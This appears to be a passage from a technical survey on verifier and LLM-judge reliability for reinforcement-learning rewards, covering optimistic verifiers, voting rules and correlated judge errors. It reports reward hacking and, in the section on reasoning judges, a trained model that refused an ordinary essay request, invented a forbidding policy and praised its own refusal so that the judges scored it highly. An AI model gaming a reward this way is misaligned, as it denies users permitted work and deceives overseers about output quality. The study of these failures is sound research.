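**Dilution.** Random noise slowed learning or made the model worse, but did not lead it towards any particular trick. At a noise rate of 15%, the verifier misread at least one of the ten features in about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The verifier's score fell further than the true reward, so it underrated the trained model. The outcome also depended on how stable the training method was. Under an earlier method that did not limit the size of each update, the same noise rate reduced the true reward to 0.083.

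The coarse and outdated verifiers did little or no harm. They often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations in the right order. GRPO-style training relies mostly on that order, so the model still improved. One of the two runs with coarse categories ended 0.065 below the average of the exact runs, slightly more than the 0.05 the team had counted as harmless.

### Optimistic and pessimistic verifiers

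Arunkumar and colleagues define the damage from a verifier as the average final true reward with the exact verifier, 0.871, minus the final true reward with the imperfect one. In the original 13 runs with imperfect verifiers, they found that

damage ≈ β·s·u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps that change the model. The best-fitting value of β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first sufficiency run, for example, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, so the formula gives 0.207. The measured damage was 0.204. The formula works less well for the outcome-only verifier, where it predicts about half of the damage.

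Optimistic verifiers therefore did 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking that reached the model. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute this to the behaviour each kind of verifier encourages. An optimistic verifier can overrate a bad behaviour that the model is able to adopt, so training moves the model towards it. A pessimistic verifier mostly withholds credit from good behaviour, which wastes part of the training but doesn't push the model towards bad behaviour.

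Most of the step judges tested on Hard2Verify are optimistic in this sense. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 80% of the steps, although only 58% were correct. GPT-5.4 was an exception, accepting about 57%. The comparison is loose, because a step judge's errors depend on the material and only those a model can learn to trigger affect training. Still, it suggests that using a typical step judge as a reward is riskier than its overall error rate implies.

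The direction of these results replicated more reliably than their size. The team repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with separate software, varying the model and the training settings. The damage was positive in all ten runs and more than two standard errors above zero in seven, but it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The team tested several possible explanations for the difference, such as numerical precision and the number of parameters trained, but none accounted for it. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage per unit of misranking, by a factor of 3.2, but the 95% interval was 1.0 to 10.5.

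A model may need some competence before it can exploit a verifier. In a replication, training a poorly prepared version of Phi-3.5-mini on the sufficiency verifier did almost no measurable harm (0.017). After the same model had more preparatory training, the harm was 0.087. The study tested no model with more than about 4 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the harm keeps growing in stronger models.

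The team also tested the original models on five real access policies that were not used in training. The model trained on sufficiency still cited nearly every relevant feature along with many irrelevant ones, yet it had the highest overall score, 0.779. The differences between models were within the margin of error, but the result shows that a combined score can hide padding even when a program calculates the score exactly. Reporting P and R separately would reveal the padding.

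### Why the LLM judge did no harm

The run with the LLM judge seems to contradict the other evidence in this section. It ended with a true reward of 0.865, almost the same as the exact verifier's average of 0.871. The audit, which had found a selection error of only 0.090 and a slightly negative bias, was a better predictor of this result than the judge's scores at the start of training. The judge had then scored explanations at 0.884 on average when their true reward was 0.731, so the team had informally expected the model to exploit it.

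The judge, a version of Claude Haiku, only had to list which of the ten features each explanation cited. The program then compared that list with the minimal sufficient reasons and calculated the reward. The judge did not have to decide whether a reason was relevant or whether the explanation was sound.

To assess a step claiming that a polynomial has no real roots, a step judge must both understand the claim and determine whether it is true. The corresponding experiment in mathematics would use a language model only to translate each step into a formal statement, and a proof checker would decide whether that statement is correct. The result therefore supports using a language model as a reader for an exact checker, but it does not show that a language model can safely decide what is correct.

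The experiment was also small, with one run on one family of tasks, 150 training steps and eight explanations per step. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, one judge appeared to work for 400 training steps before the model learned to exploit it, so a longer run might have ended differently here too.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Many judges are more accurate when they reason before giving a verdict, so reasoning might also make them harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general requests, such as writing an essay, where no program can check the answer. Its judges score whole answers from 0 to 9, so this is indirect evidence about step judges.

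The team treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others first wrote out their reasoning in the style of gpt-oss-120b. The team then used each judge's scores as the reward to train three small models for up to 1,200 steps, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

With the judges that did not reason, the training score rose to almost 9 while the gold-standard score eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores rose, though the gold-standard score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps before climbing quickly. A developer looking only at the scores would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

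When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, one trained model refused and claimed a policy prohibited such essays. It then invented the text of that policy, added a marker suggesting its answer had ended, and praised its own refusal. The gold-standard judge accepted the invented policy as real and gave the response a high score. The team found the same strategy throughout more than 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

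The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 gave the 8-billion-parameter model a score of 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Using a different or stronger judge for the final evaluation is therefore not enough to detect this kind of failure. In mathematics, developers can also check final answers and sometimes formal proofs, but they have no such check when a step judge is used on informal arguments.

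Ordinary accuracy tests did not predict what would happen when models were trained against the judges. Given a list of criteria written by gpt-oss-120b for each request, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 89.7 for agreement with the gold standard, where 100 is perfect. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3. In training, the gold-standard score fell with the first judge and rose with the second, but the rise came from deceiving the gold standard. Liu and colleagues found the outright refusals only by reading the models' outputs.

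## When does voting raise precision in theory?

A majority vote is more reliable than a single judge if each judge is right more often than not and the judges' errors are independent. Many step judges accept most correct steps but also most wrong ones, and a majority vote among such judges accepts even more wrong steps than one judge does. Requiring every judge to accept a step raises precision in theory, but also rejects more correct steps. Most of the calculations below assume independent errors, which makes them optimistic.

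### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges, k, answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right with probability p. The probability that the majority is right is

P_k = Σ C(k, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(k−j), summed from j = (k + 1)/2 to k,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j judges out of k. With three judges, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are. For p = 0.8, this gives

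P_3 = 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

With five judges, the terms for five, four and three right answers give

P_5 = 0.3277 + 0.4096 + 0.2048 = 0.942.

| Each judge's p | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.942 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 |

If p is above one half, each added pair of judges makes the majority more reliable, and P_k approaches 1. If p is below one half, P_k approaches 0.

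Judges who do not communicate may still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who vote in secret still share evidence, concepts and methods, which make their errors coincide. Language models' errors also coincide. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a majority vote of nine judges was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent.

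Under Condorcet's assumptions, split votes are normal. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. The majority is less likely to be right when the margin is narrow. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 vote.

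### Why average accuracy is the wrong p

On Hard2Verify, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 97.5% of correct steps and rejected 43.7% of wrong ones. With 58% of the steps correct, its overall accuracy was

0.58 × 0.975 + 0.42 × 0.437 = 0.749.

Putting p = 0.749 into Condorcet's formula suggests that a majority of three such judges would be right 84% of the time. But no step has this average accuracy. A correct step has p = 0.975 and a wrong step has p = 0.437, so the formula has to be applied to each kind separately:

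- For correct steps, P_3 = 0.998.
- For wrong steps, P_3 = 0.406.

The majority's overall accuracy is then 0.58 × 0.998 + 0.42 × 0.406 = 0.749, the same as for one judge. Voting corrects nearly all the false rejections but adds about as many false acceptances.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem for this case, which requires a judge to be right more than half the time in each possible state of the world. In a criminal trial, for example, jurors must usually be right both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. Most step judges don't meet this requirement on hard mathematics. In the results of Pandit and colleagues, 22 of the 29 judges rejected fewer than half of the wrong steps. A very large panel of judges like Claude Sonnet 4 would accept every step by majority, and its precision would fall to 58%, the share of steps that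 are correct.

### The condition for higher precision

Let a be the TPR of a judge or panel and b the share of wrong steps that it accepts (1 − TNR). The formula for precision is simpler when written as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = π/(1 − π) × a/b.

Voting does not change π, the share of steps that are correct. It therefore raises precision only if it raises a/b, the acceptance rate for correct steps divided by the acceptance rate for wrong steps.

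A majority of three independent judges changes a to 3a² − 2a³ and b to 3b² − 2b³. The new ratio is

a/b × a(3 − 2a) / [b(3 − 2b)].

For a judge that accepts correct steps more often than wrong ones, the second factor is greater than 1 only if a + b < 1.5. In terms of the usual rates, a majority of three raises precision only if

TPR − TNR < 0.5.

For Claude Sonnet 4 the difference is 0.975 − 0.437 = 0.538, so a majority vote slightly lowers precision.

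Under the unanimity rule, the ratio becomes (a/b)³. This is an improvement whenever a is larger than b, even if the judge accepts most wrong steps.

The three precisions for the Claude Sonnet 4 example are:

- **One judge:** 0.58 × 0.975 / (0.58 × 0.975 + 0.42 × 0.563) = 0.5655/0.8020 = 0.705.
- **Majority of three:** 0.58 × 0.998 / (0.58 × 0.998 + 0.42 × 0.594) = 0.5789/0.8284 = 0.699.
- **Unanimity of three:** 0.58 × 0.975³ / (0.58 × 0.975³ + 0.42 × 0.563³) = 0.5376/0.6125 = 0.878.

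Applied to the 1,080 correct and 780 wrong steps of Hard2Verify, the rules would give these results:

| Rule | TPR | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.975 | 1,053 | 439 | 0.705 |
| Majority of three | 0.998 | 1,078 | 463 | 0.699 |
| Unanimity of three | 0.927 | 1,001 | 139 | 0.878 |

Compared with a single judge, the majority rule accepts 25 more correct steps and 24 more wrong ones, so a majority of over-accepting judges is no better a filter than one of them. The unanimity rule accepts 52 fewer correct steps but 300 fewer wrong ones.

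The majority rule does help judges that are good at catching errors. The next table shows the same calculation for three other judges from Hard2Verify, each voting with two independent copies of itself.

| Judge | TPR − TNR | Precision, one judge | Precision, majority | Precision, unanimity | TPR, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 86% | 92% | 99% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.33 | 77% | 81% | 95% | 84% |
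| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.88 | 60% | 59% | 64% | 95% |

Llama-3.3-70B gains little even from unanimity, because it accepts 90% of wrong steps and three such judges would still all accept 73% of them.

### Why one rejection should count for more

The majority rule fails here because it gives acceptances and rejections equal weight. An acceptance by Claude Sonnet 4 multiplies the odds that a step is correct by 0.975/0.563 = 1.73. A rejection multiplies them by 0.025/0.437 = 0.057, or divides them by about 17. Even five acceptances do not quite offset one rejection.

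Before any vote, the odds that a step is correct are 0.58/0.42 = 1.38. After two acceptances and one rejection they are

1.38 × 1.73² × 0.057 ≈ 0.24,

which is a probability of 19%. Four out of five steps that pass by two votes to one are therefore wrong. In Condorcet's symmetric model, with p = 0.75 and both answers equally likely, a 2–1 majority would be right 75% of the time.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, give a similar argument for rejecting a proof if any one of several checks finds an error. A single check is unlikely to notice an error, so repeated checks make it more likely that at least one will. False alarms are rarer, they argue, because models usually give sound reasons before they point to an error. Majority voting discards the rare successful check, and in their preliminary tests it had almost no effect.

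The argument depends on the judge. The team examined proofs that graders had marked as correct but a model had rejected using a method that checks each proof as a whole and then in parts. Of GPT-5's 20 rejections, nine identified a critical error that the graders had missed, nine concerned minor errors and two were baseless. Of the 20 rejections by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 were baseless. The labels may therefore understate a strong judge's TPR, while a weak judge's lone rejection deserves less trust.

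### Steps of differing difficulty

The calculations so far also assume that a judge has the same chance of catching every wrong step. In practice, that chance varies between steps. The table shows three ways a judge could reach a TNR of 60%, and how three independent runs would change that rate in each case.

| Chance of catching each wrong step | One run | Majority of three | Reject if any run rejects |
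|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every step | 60% | 65% | 94% |
| 0.9 for half the steps, 0.3 for the rest | 60% | 59% | 83% |
| 1 for 60% of the steps, 0 for the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The same average can thus produce a large gain, a small loss or no change. The unanimity rule never lowers TNR, but it cannot catch an error that every run misses, so the precision of 0.878 calculated above is optimistic.

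According to a further jury theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, as the number of votes grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the share of items on which a single vote is right with probability above one half, plus half the share on which that probability is exactly one half. With enough repeated votes, the majority almost always matches the judge's more frequent answer to each item, whether or not that answer is right.

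*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) shows this pattern, though on a different task. Judges decided whether a model's output met a single stated requirement, such as not revealing an assistant's hidden instructions to the user. The outputs were research reports and records of coding agents at work, and the coding records averaged about 49,000 tokens. People had labelled every item.

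The team ran gpt-oss-120B nine times on each item in a sample of about 170 coding items. They estimated p for each item as the share of runs that gave the right verdict, then calculated how often a majority vote would be right:

| Items | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p below one half (19.8% of items) | 10.5% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 0% |

On the other 80.2% of items, where p was above one half, 99.6% of verdicts were right after seven votes. The figure of 0% after nine votes is partly an artefact, because Peng and colleagues used the same nine runs to sort the items and to count the votes. A nine-vote majority therefore had to be wrong on every item in the lower group. Nine runs are also too few to sort borderline items reliably. An item with a true p of 0.6 would land in the lower group about 27% of the time. The single-vote figure of 10.5% is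 more informative, because it shows that the judge was consistently wrong on most of the items in the lower group.

The judge's overall score rose by 0.6 points with three votes but fell by 3.6 points with nine. This score gives equal weight to met and unmet requirements, although only 17% of the coding items in the full benchmark are unmet. Voting would lower the score if the judge's consistent errors were mostly false acceptances, which is plausible because a stricter prompt raised the same judge's score by 8.5 points. The other five judges gained 0.6 to 4.0 points from nine votes on the coding items, mostly from the first three to five votes.

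Judges can also consistently reject valid solutions. In Mazdarani and Toxtli's tests, the judges rejected most valid but unusual solutions to simple equations. Requiring a unanimous vote to accept a solution would make this problem worse, because a single rejection is enough to discard a valid one.

### Choosing a rule by the cost of errors

The best rule depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong step than to reject a correct one. Let F be the cost of a false acceptance divided by the cost of a false rejection. A developer who wants to minimise the expected cost should accept a step if the odds that it is correct, given the votes, exceed F. For three independent judges like Claude Sonnet 4, those odds are 7.2 after a unanimous acceptance and 0.24 after a 2–1 vote to accept. This leads to the following choices:

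| Relative cost of a false acceptance (F) | Best rule for three judges |
|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.24 | Accept by majority |
| 0.24 to 7.2 | Accept only if unanimous |
| Above 7.2 | Accept nothing without more evidence |

Unanimity is thus the best choice even when the two errors are equally bad, and it then raises overall accuracy from 75% to 88%. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that the majority rule minimises errors when both answers are equally likely and the judges are independent and have the same p above one half. Judges that treat correct and wrong steps so differently do not meet these conditions.

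When a developer uses verdicts as a reward, false acceptances probably do more harm than false rejections, since optimistic verifiers did more damage in the training experiments of Arunkumar and colleagues. When a developer has few candidate solutions, rejecting a good one may do more harm. Requiring unanimity also rejects more flawless traces. If three judges err independently, they all accept a flawless eight-step trace with probability 0.975²⁴ ≈ 54%, compared with 82% for a single judge.

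People who use a judge to find errors care about a different precision, the share of error flags that are right. Barkallah and colleagues point out that when one flag is enough to reject a proof, extra runs can only add flags, so the panel finds more errors but the precision of its flags tends to fall. In the Claude Sonnet 4 example, requiring all three judges to accept a step, instead of just one, raises the share of wrong steps caught from 44% to 82% and lowers the precision of the flags from 93% to 89%.

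**Thresholds between majority and unanimity.** Requiring every judge to accept a step becomes too strict as the panel grows, because almost every correct step eventually receives a false rejection. *Are qualified majority rules special?* shows that the best threshold depends on the judges' ability, the size of the panel and any prior reason to favour one answer. With 14 independent judges like Claude Sonnet 4, and if false acceptances and false rejections are equally bad, the best rule would reject a step once three judges reject it. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) proposes a similar rule, called a minority veto, for judges that accept too many outputs on a task other than step checking. Its main version rejects an output when at least four of 14 judges vote to reject it.

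A panel with an even number of judges needs a rule for ties, and that rule can matter more than the number of judges. Two judges like Claude Sonnet 4 have a precision of 81% if a tie means rejection and 63% if it means acceptance. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, works out when changing one vote can change the result. In an odd panel, one vote can change the result only if the margin was one. In an even panel that rejects ties, it can change the result only if exactly half the judges accept, or one more than half. A developer who plans to replace one judge's vote with the result of a software test can therefore skip the test in all other cases.

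**Weighted votes.** If judges differ in accuracy, the more accurate ones should have more influence. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) analyses a rule from 1982 that gives a judge with accuracy p the weight ln(p/(1 − p)). This rule is optimal in the symmetric case if the judges are independent and their accuracies are known. A judge with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20 and one with p = 0.7 gets 0.85, so two of the weaker judges cannot outvote the stronger one.

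A step judge needs two weights, ln(TPR/(1 − TNR)) when it accepts a step and ln((1 − TPR)/TNR) when it rejects one. Suppose GPT-5 rejects a step and two independent judges with Llama-3.3-70B's error rates accept it. The majority rule accepts the step, but the Hard2Verify rates imply only an 11% chance that it is correct, because Llama accepts correct and incorrect steps at about the same rate.

The weights have to be estimated from labelled steps, and small errors can matter. If Claude Sonnet 4's true TPR were 95% instead of 97.5%, a rejection would divide the odds by about 9 instead of 17. Berend and Kontorovich also show that when the accuracies are estimated, standard frequentist statistics no longer provides a single optimal rule.

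**Averaged scores.** Voting discards each judge's confidence. If three judges give a step probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 of being correct, a majority vote accepts it, but the average is 0.38, which favours rejecting it. If a false acceptance is F times as harmful as a false rejection, a developer can accept a step only when its average exceeds F/(1 + F), which is 0.75 when F is 3. This works only if the average is an accurate probability, and it is too high when all the judges overrate a step.

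**Voting on steps or on traces.** A panel can vote on each step and accept the trace if every step passes, or each judge can give a verdict on the whole trace before the panel votes. Under the majority rule, the two procedures can give different results. Suppose one judge accepts both steps of a two-step trace, another rejects only step 1 and a third rejects only step 2. Each step passes by two votes to one, so a vote by step accepts the trace. But two of the three judges found an error, so a vote on the whole trace rejects it. Philosophers and legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) compares three committee rules and finds that none is best for every level of competence and every weighting of the two kinds of error. Under the unanimity rule, the two procedures always give the same result, because both accept a trace only if every judge accepts every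 step.

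## How independent are the errors of different judges?

Different language models make many of their mistakes on the same items. In two studies from 2026, panels of 9 and 32 models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Neither study involved reasoning steps, and nobody appears to have published an equivalent figure for judges of reasoning steps. Shared mistakes do the most damage when verdicts are limited to yes or no, because two judges that are wrong about the same step must then give the same wrong verdict.

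### Error correlation and effective votes

For each item, record a 1 if a judge is wrong and a 0 if it is right. The error correlation φ between two judges is the ordinary correlation between their two lists. If the judges are wrong with probabilities e₁ and e₂, and both are wrong with probability e₁₂, then

φ = (e₁₂ − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30% of items. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9% of items and φ is 0. If both are wrong on 17% of items, φ is (0.17 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.38. If they are wrong on exactly the same items, φ is 1.

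The average of k independent votes, each with variance v, has variance v/k. If every pair of votes has correlation φ, the variance rises to v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The effective number of votes n is the number of independent votes that would have this same variance:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling, where neighbours tend to give similar answers. For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391,

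n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

Five such judges already carry 1.95 effective votes, and no number of them can carry more than 1/0.391 = 2.56.

### Nine judges

These figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Guneet Kohli of Apple tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of events. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of these three datasets. Each item had been labelled by 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. On a fourth dataset, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two answers to a request.

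| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

For the prediction, Kohli simulated judges that had the real judges' error patterns but voted independently. The simulation used separate error rates for items with high, medium and low human agreement, to account for some items being harder for everyone. Accounting for this explained only 6.8% of the 22-point shortfall on MNLI.

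All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them, while unanimous independent judges would be right about 99.98% of the time. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority verdict was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one judge dissented.

Alternatives to a simple majority vote recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy on any dataset. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. When all nine judges give the same wrong answer, no positive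 weights can change the result.

Choosing judges from different companies made little difference either. On MNLI, the average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. But longer reasoning can make a single judge of reasoning steps more accurate, so a panel of such judges might still benefit from it.

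### Beating the average judge or the best one

An earlier result, more favourable to panels, seems to conflict with these findings. In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed PoLL, a panel of smaller models from different families, and reported that it outperformed single large judges across six datasets. Kohli argues that the two studies use different baselines, because Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average individual judge, while Kohli used the best one.

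On MNLI, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel beat a typical member by 4.5 points but only matched the best. But a developer needs labelled items to find out which judge is best, and the best judge changes with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, yet on MNLI it was right only 68.3% of the time, 3.7 points below the panel. A panel can therefore be a reasonable choice for a developer without labels, even if it has only two effective votes.

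### Thirty-two judges

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 newer models from ten companies on items from the same three inference datasets. The models included versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The correlations for 32 judges in this table are derived from the effective votes reported in the paper.

| Dataset | φ, 9 judges | Effective votes | φ, 32 judges | Effective votes |
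|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 0.49 | 1.97 |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 0.43 | 2.23 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 0.48 | 2.00 |

The larger panel had slightly fewer effective votes because its judges' errors were more strongly correlated. This may be partly because several of its models are successive versions from one company. At a correlation of 0.49, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about two independent votes.

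People often disagree about these items, so Li and colleagues also compared the panel's votes with the spread of human labels. If 60% of people choose one label and 40% another, a panel that splits the same way makes no error by this measure. The 32 judges matched the human spread about as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. The panel looks somewhat better by this measure, but is still equivalent to far fewer than 32 people.

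The most accurate judges did not make the best panel, because they made many of the same mistakes and so were partly redundant. Li and colleagues scored every possible panel of five and of seven judges on the three inference datasets and on a set of online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. They then looked for improvements from replacing one or two of the five or seven most accurate judges. For both panel sizes on all four datasets, they found a replacement that raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the judges' departures from the human labels 25% to 56% more varied, on one measure. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth for individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

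The accuracy gains are small and probably overstated. The team used the same 1,000 items to choose among thousands of candidate panels and to score them, so the winner's lead is partly luck, as in best-of-K selection. A gain of 0.1 points is a single item. Still, the result suggests that developers assembling a panel should measure which judges fail together as well as how often each one fails.

### Shared wrong answers

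*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on four-option exam questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they chose among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This may be another reason the newer panel of 32 had more correlated errors.

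Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because the judge marked their wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistakes. A step judge can read the writer's argument before deciding, so it may catch some errors it would have made itself. But it could accept a false theorem for the same reason the writer used it.

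Sometimes every judge on a panel gets the same item wrong. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models, in 11 configurations, judge the plausibility of events. The hardest 30 sentences describe events that are meant to be implausible but not obviously so, such as a scuba diver fishing for trout with a rod on a riverbank. All 11 configurations misjudged the same five of these sentences. A majority vote of the six better configurations was right on 48% of the 30, compared with 57% for the best single configuration. But human ratings also varied most on these sentences, and *STRIVE* attributes the limit on accuracy to their ambiguity.

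### Do bad labels create the correlation?

Mistaken labels can make judges' independent errors look shared. If an item's label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly counts as wrong on that item.

This effect can be large. Suppose judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is truly wrong on 10% of items and their errors are independent. Suppose also that 10% of the labels are wrong, at random. Measured against these labels, each judge appears wrong on 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of items. Two judges both appear wrong on 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 9% of items. The measured correlation is therefore

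φ = (0.09 − 0.18²) / (0.18 × 0.82) = 0.39.

Nine independent judges would therefore appear to have only 2.18 effective votes. Labels this unreliable occur in mathematics. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the people who labelled one large collection of proofs were 90.4% accurate.

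Ambiguity explains some of the shared errors in the nine-judge study, but probably not most of them. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, where every item has a fixed correct answer, they amounted to 1.99 effective votes.

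Even when people agree on a label, it may not match the question the judges were given. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 84 items on which Jev, the system that outputs probabilities, was confident but wrong. Three language models each repeated 80 or 81 of these errors. One possible reason is that the criterion's wording clearly supports one answer while the label gives another. Step labels could have the same problem, for instance if annotators reject a step for lacking a justification that the judge's instructions did not require.

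The measured correlation between judges' errors is also too low if the people or models that produced the labels share the judges' misconceptions, because the shared mistakes then count as correct answers. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate this overlap, but every real panel in its tests failed the preliminary check that the method requires.

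### How far the results apply to step checking

A single correlation over all steps would be misleading, because most step judges are much worse on wrong steps than on correct ones. Suppose two judges have Claude Sonnet 4's error rates on Hard2Verify, and their errors are independent among the correct steps and among the wrong steps. Each judge is wrong on 25% of all steps, and both are wrong on 13%, because nearly all their mistakes are on wrong steps. The overall correlation is 0.38, so nine such judges would seem to provide only 2.25 effective votes. But requiring three of them to be unanimous would raise precision as much as it would for independent judges.

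A useful study of step judges would therefore report φ separately for correct and wrong steps, because the value for wrong steps determines how many errors get past a panel. Kohli made the equivalent check on MNLI. Among items with the same correct label, the panel still had only 1.85 to 2.40 effective votes, so differences in error rate between labels do not explain the correlation there.

The closest published evidence concerns whole answers and proofs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) used verdicts from eight language-model judges on solutions to competition problems. Of the 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six judges, so a majority vote would have accepted them too. Eight independent judges would produce the same figure if each accepted about 61% of wrong answers, so this result alone does not prove that the errors were correlated.

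Two judges of proofs can share many of their errors or only a few. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a verifier judges each olympiad proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight judgements are favourable. One version of the verifier accepted eight incorrect proofs. A second version, trained with reinforcement learning, rejected six of those eight, while a third, more permissive verifier rejected only two. The overlap in errors therefore depended heavily on the choice of second judge, although this comparison covers only eight proofs, and a separate jury, which may have made mistakes, decided which proofs were correct.

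Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the scores of different judges to select the best of eight proofs for each of 60 problems. The average generally did no better than the best single judge. This could be because the judges share errors, or because including weaker judges made the average less accurate.

Some developers treat agreement among labellers as evidence that a step label is right. *DC-W2S* (2026), a method for training PRMs on biological reasoning, scores the reliability of each step label as 1 minus the variance of several automatic labellers' verdicts. If all the labellers accept a wrong step, the variance is zero and the label receives the highest score. The method also checks whether similar steps receive consistent verdicts, but this check would miss a misconception that affects all the similar steps. For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) instead estimates when judges are likely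 to miss the same error, and sends risky acceptances for a further check against evidence.

### When independent solvers beat PRMs

Panels can work much better when their members solve the problem themselves instead of judging a solution. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Four models from different companies, including Qwen3-235B, then each solved the problem once without seeing those solutions. Liu selected a solution whose final answer matched the panel's most common answer.

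| Selection method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of four solvers | 96.6% | 56.7% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6% | 50.0% | 32.3% |
| ThinkPRM-14B, a generative PRM | 93.6% | 33.3% | 26.8% |
| Most common answer among the 12 solutions | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Perfect selection | 98.6% | 56.7% | 53.0% |

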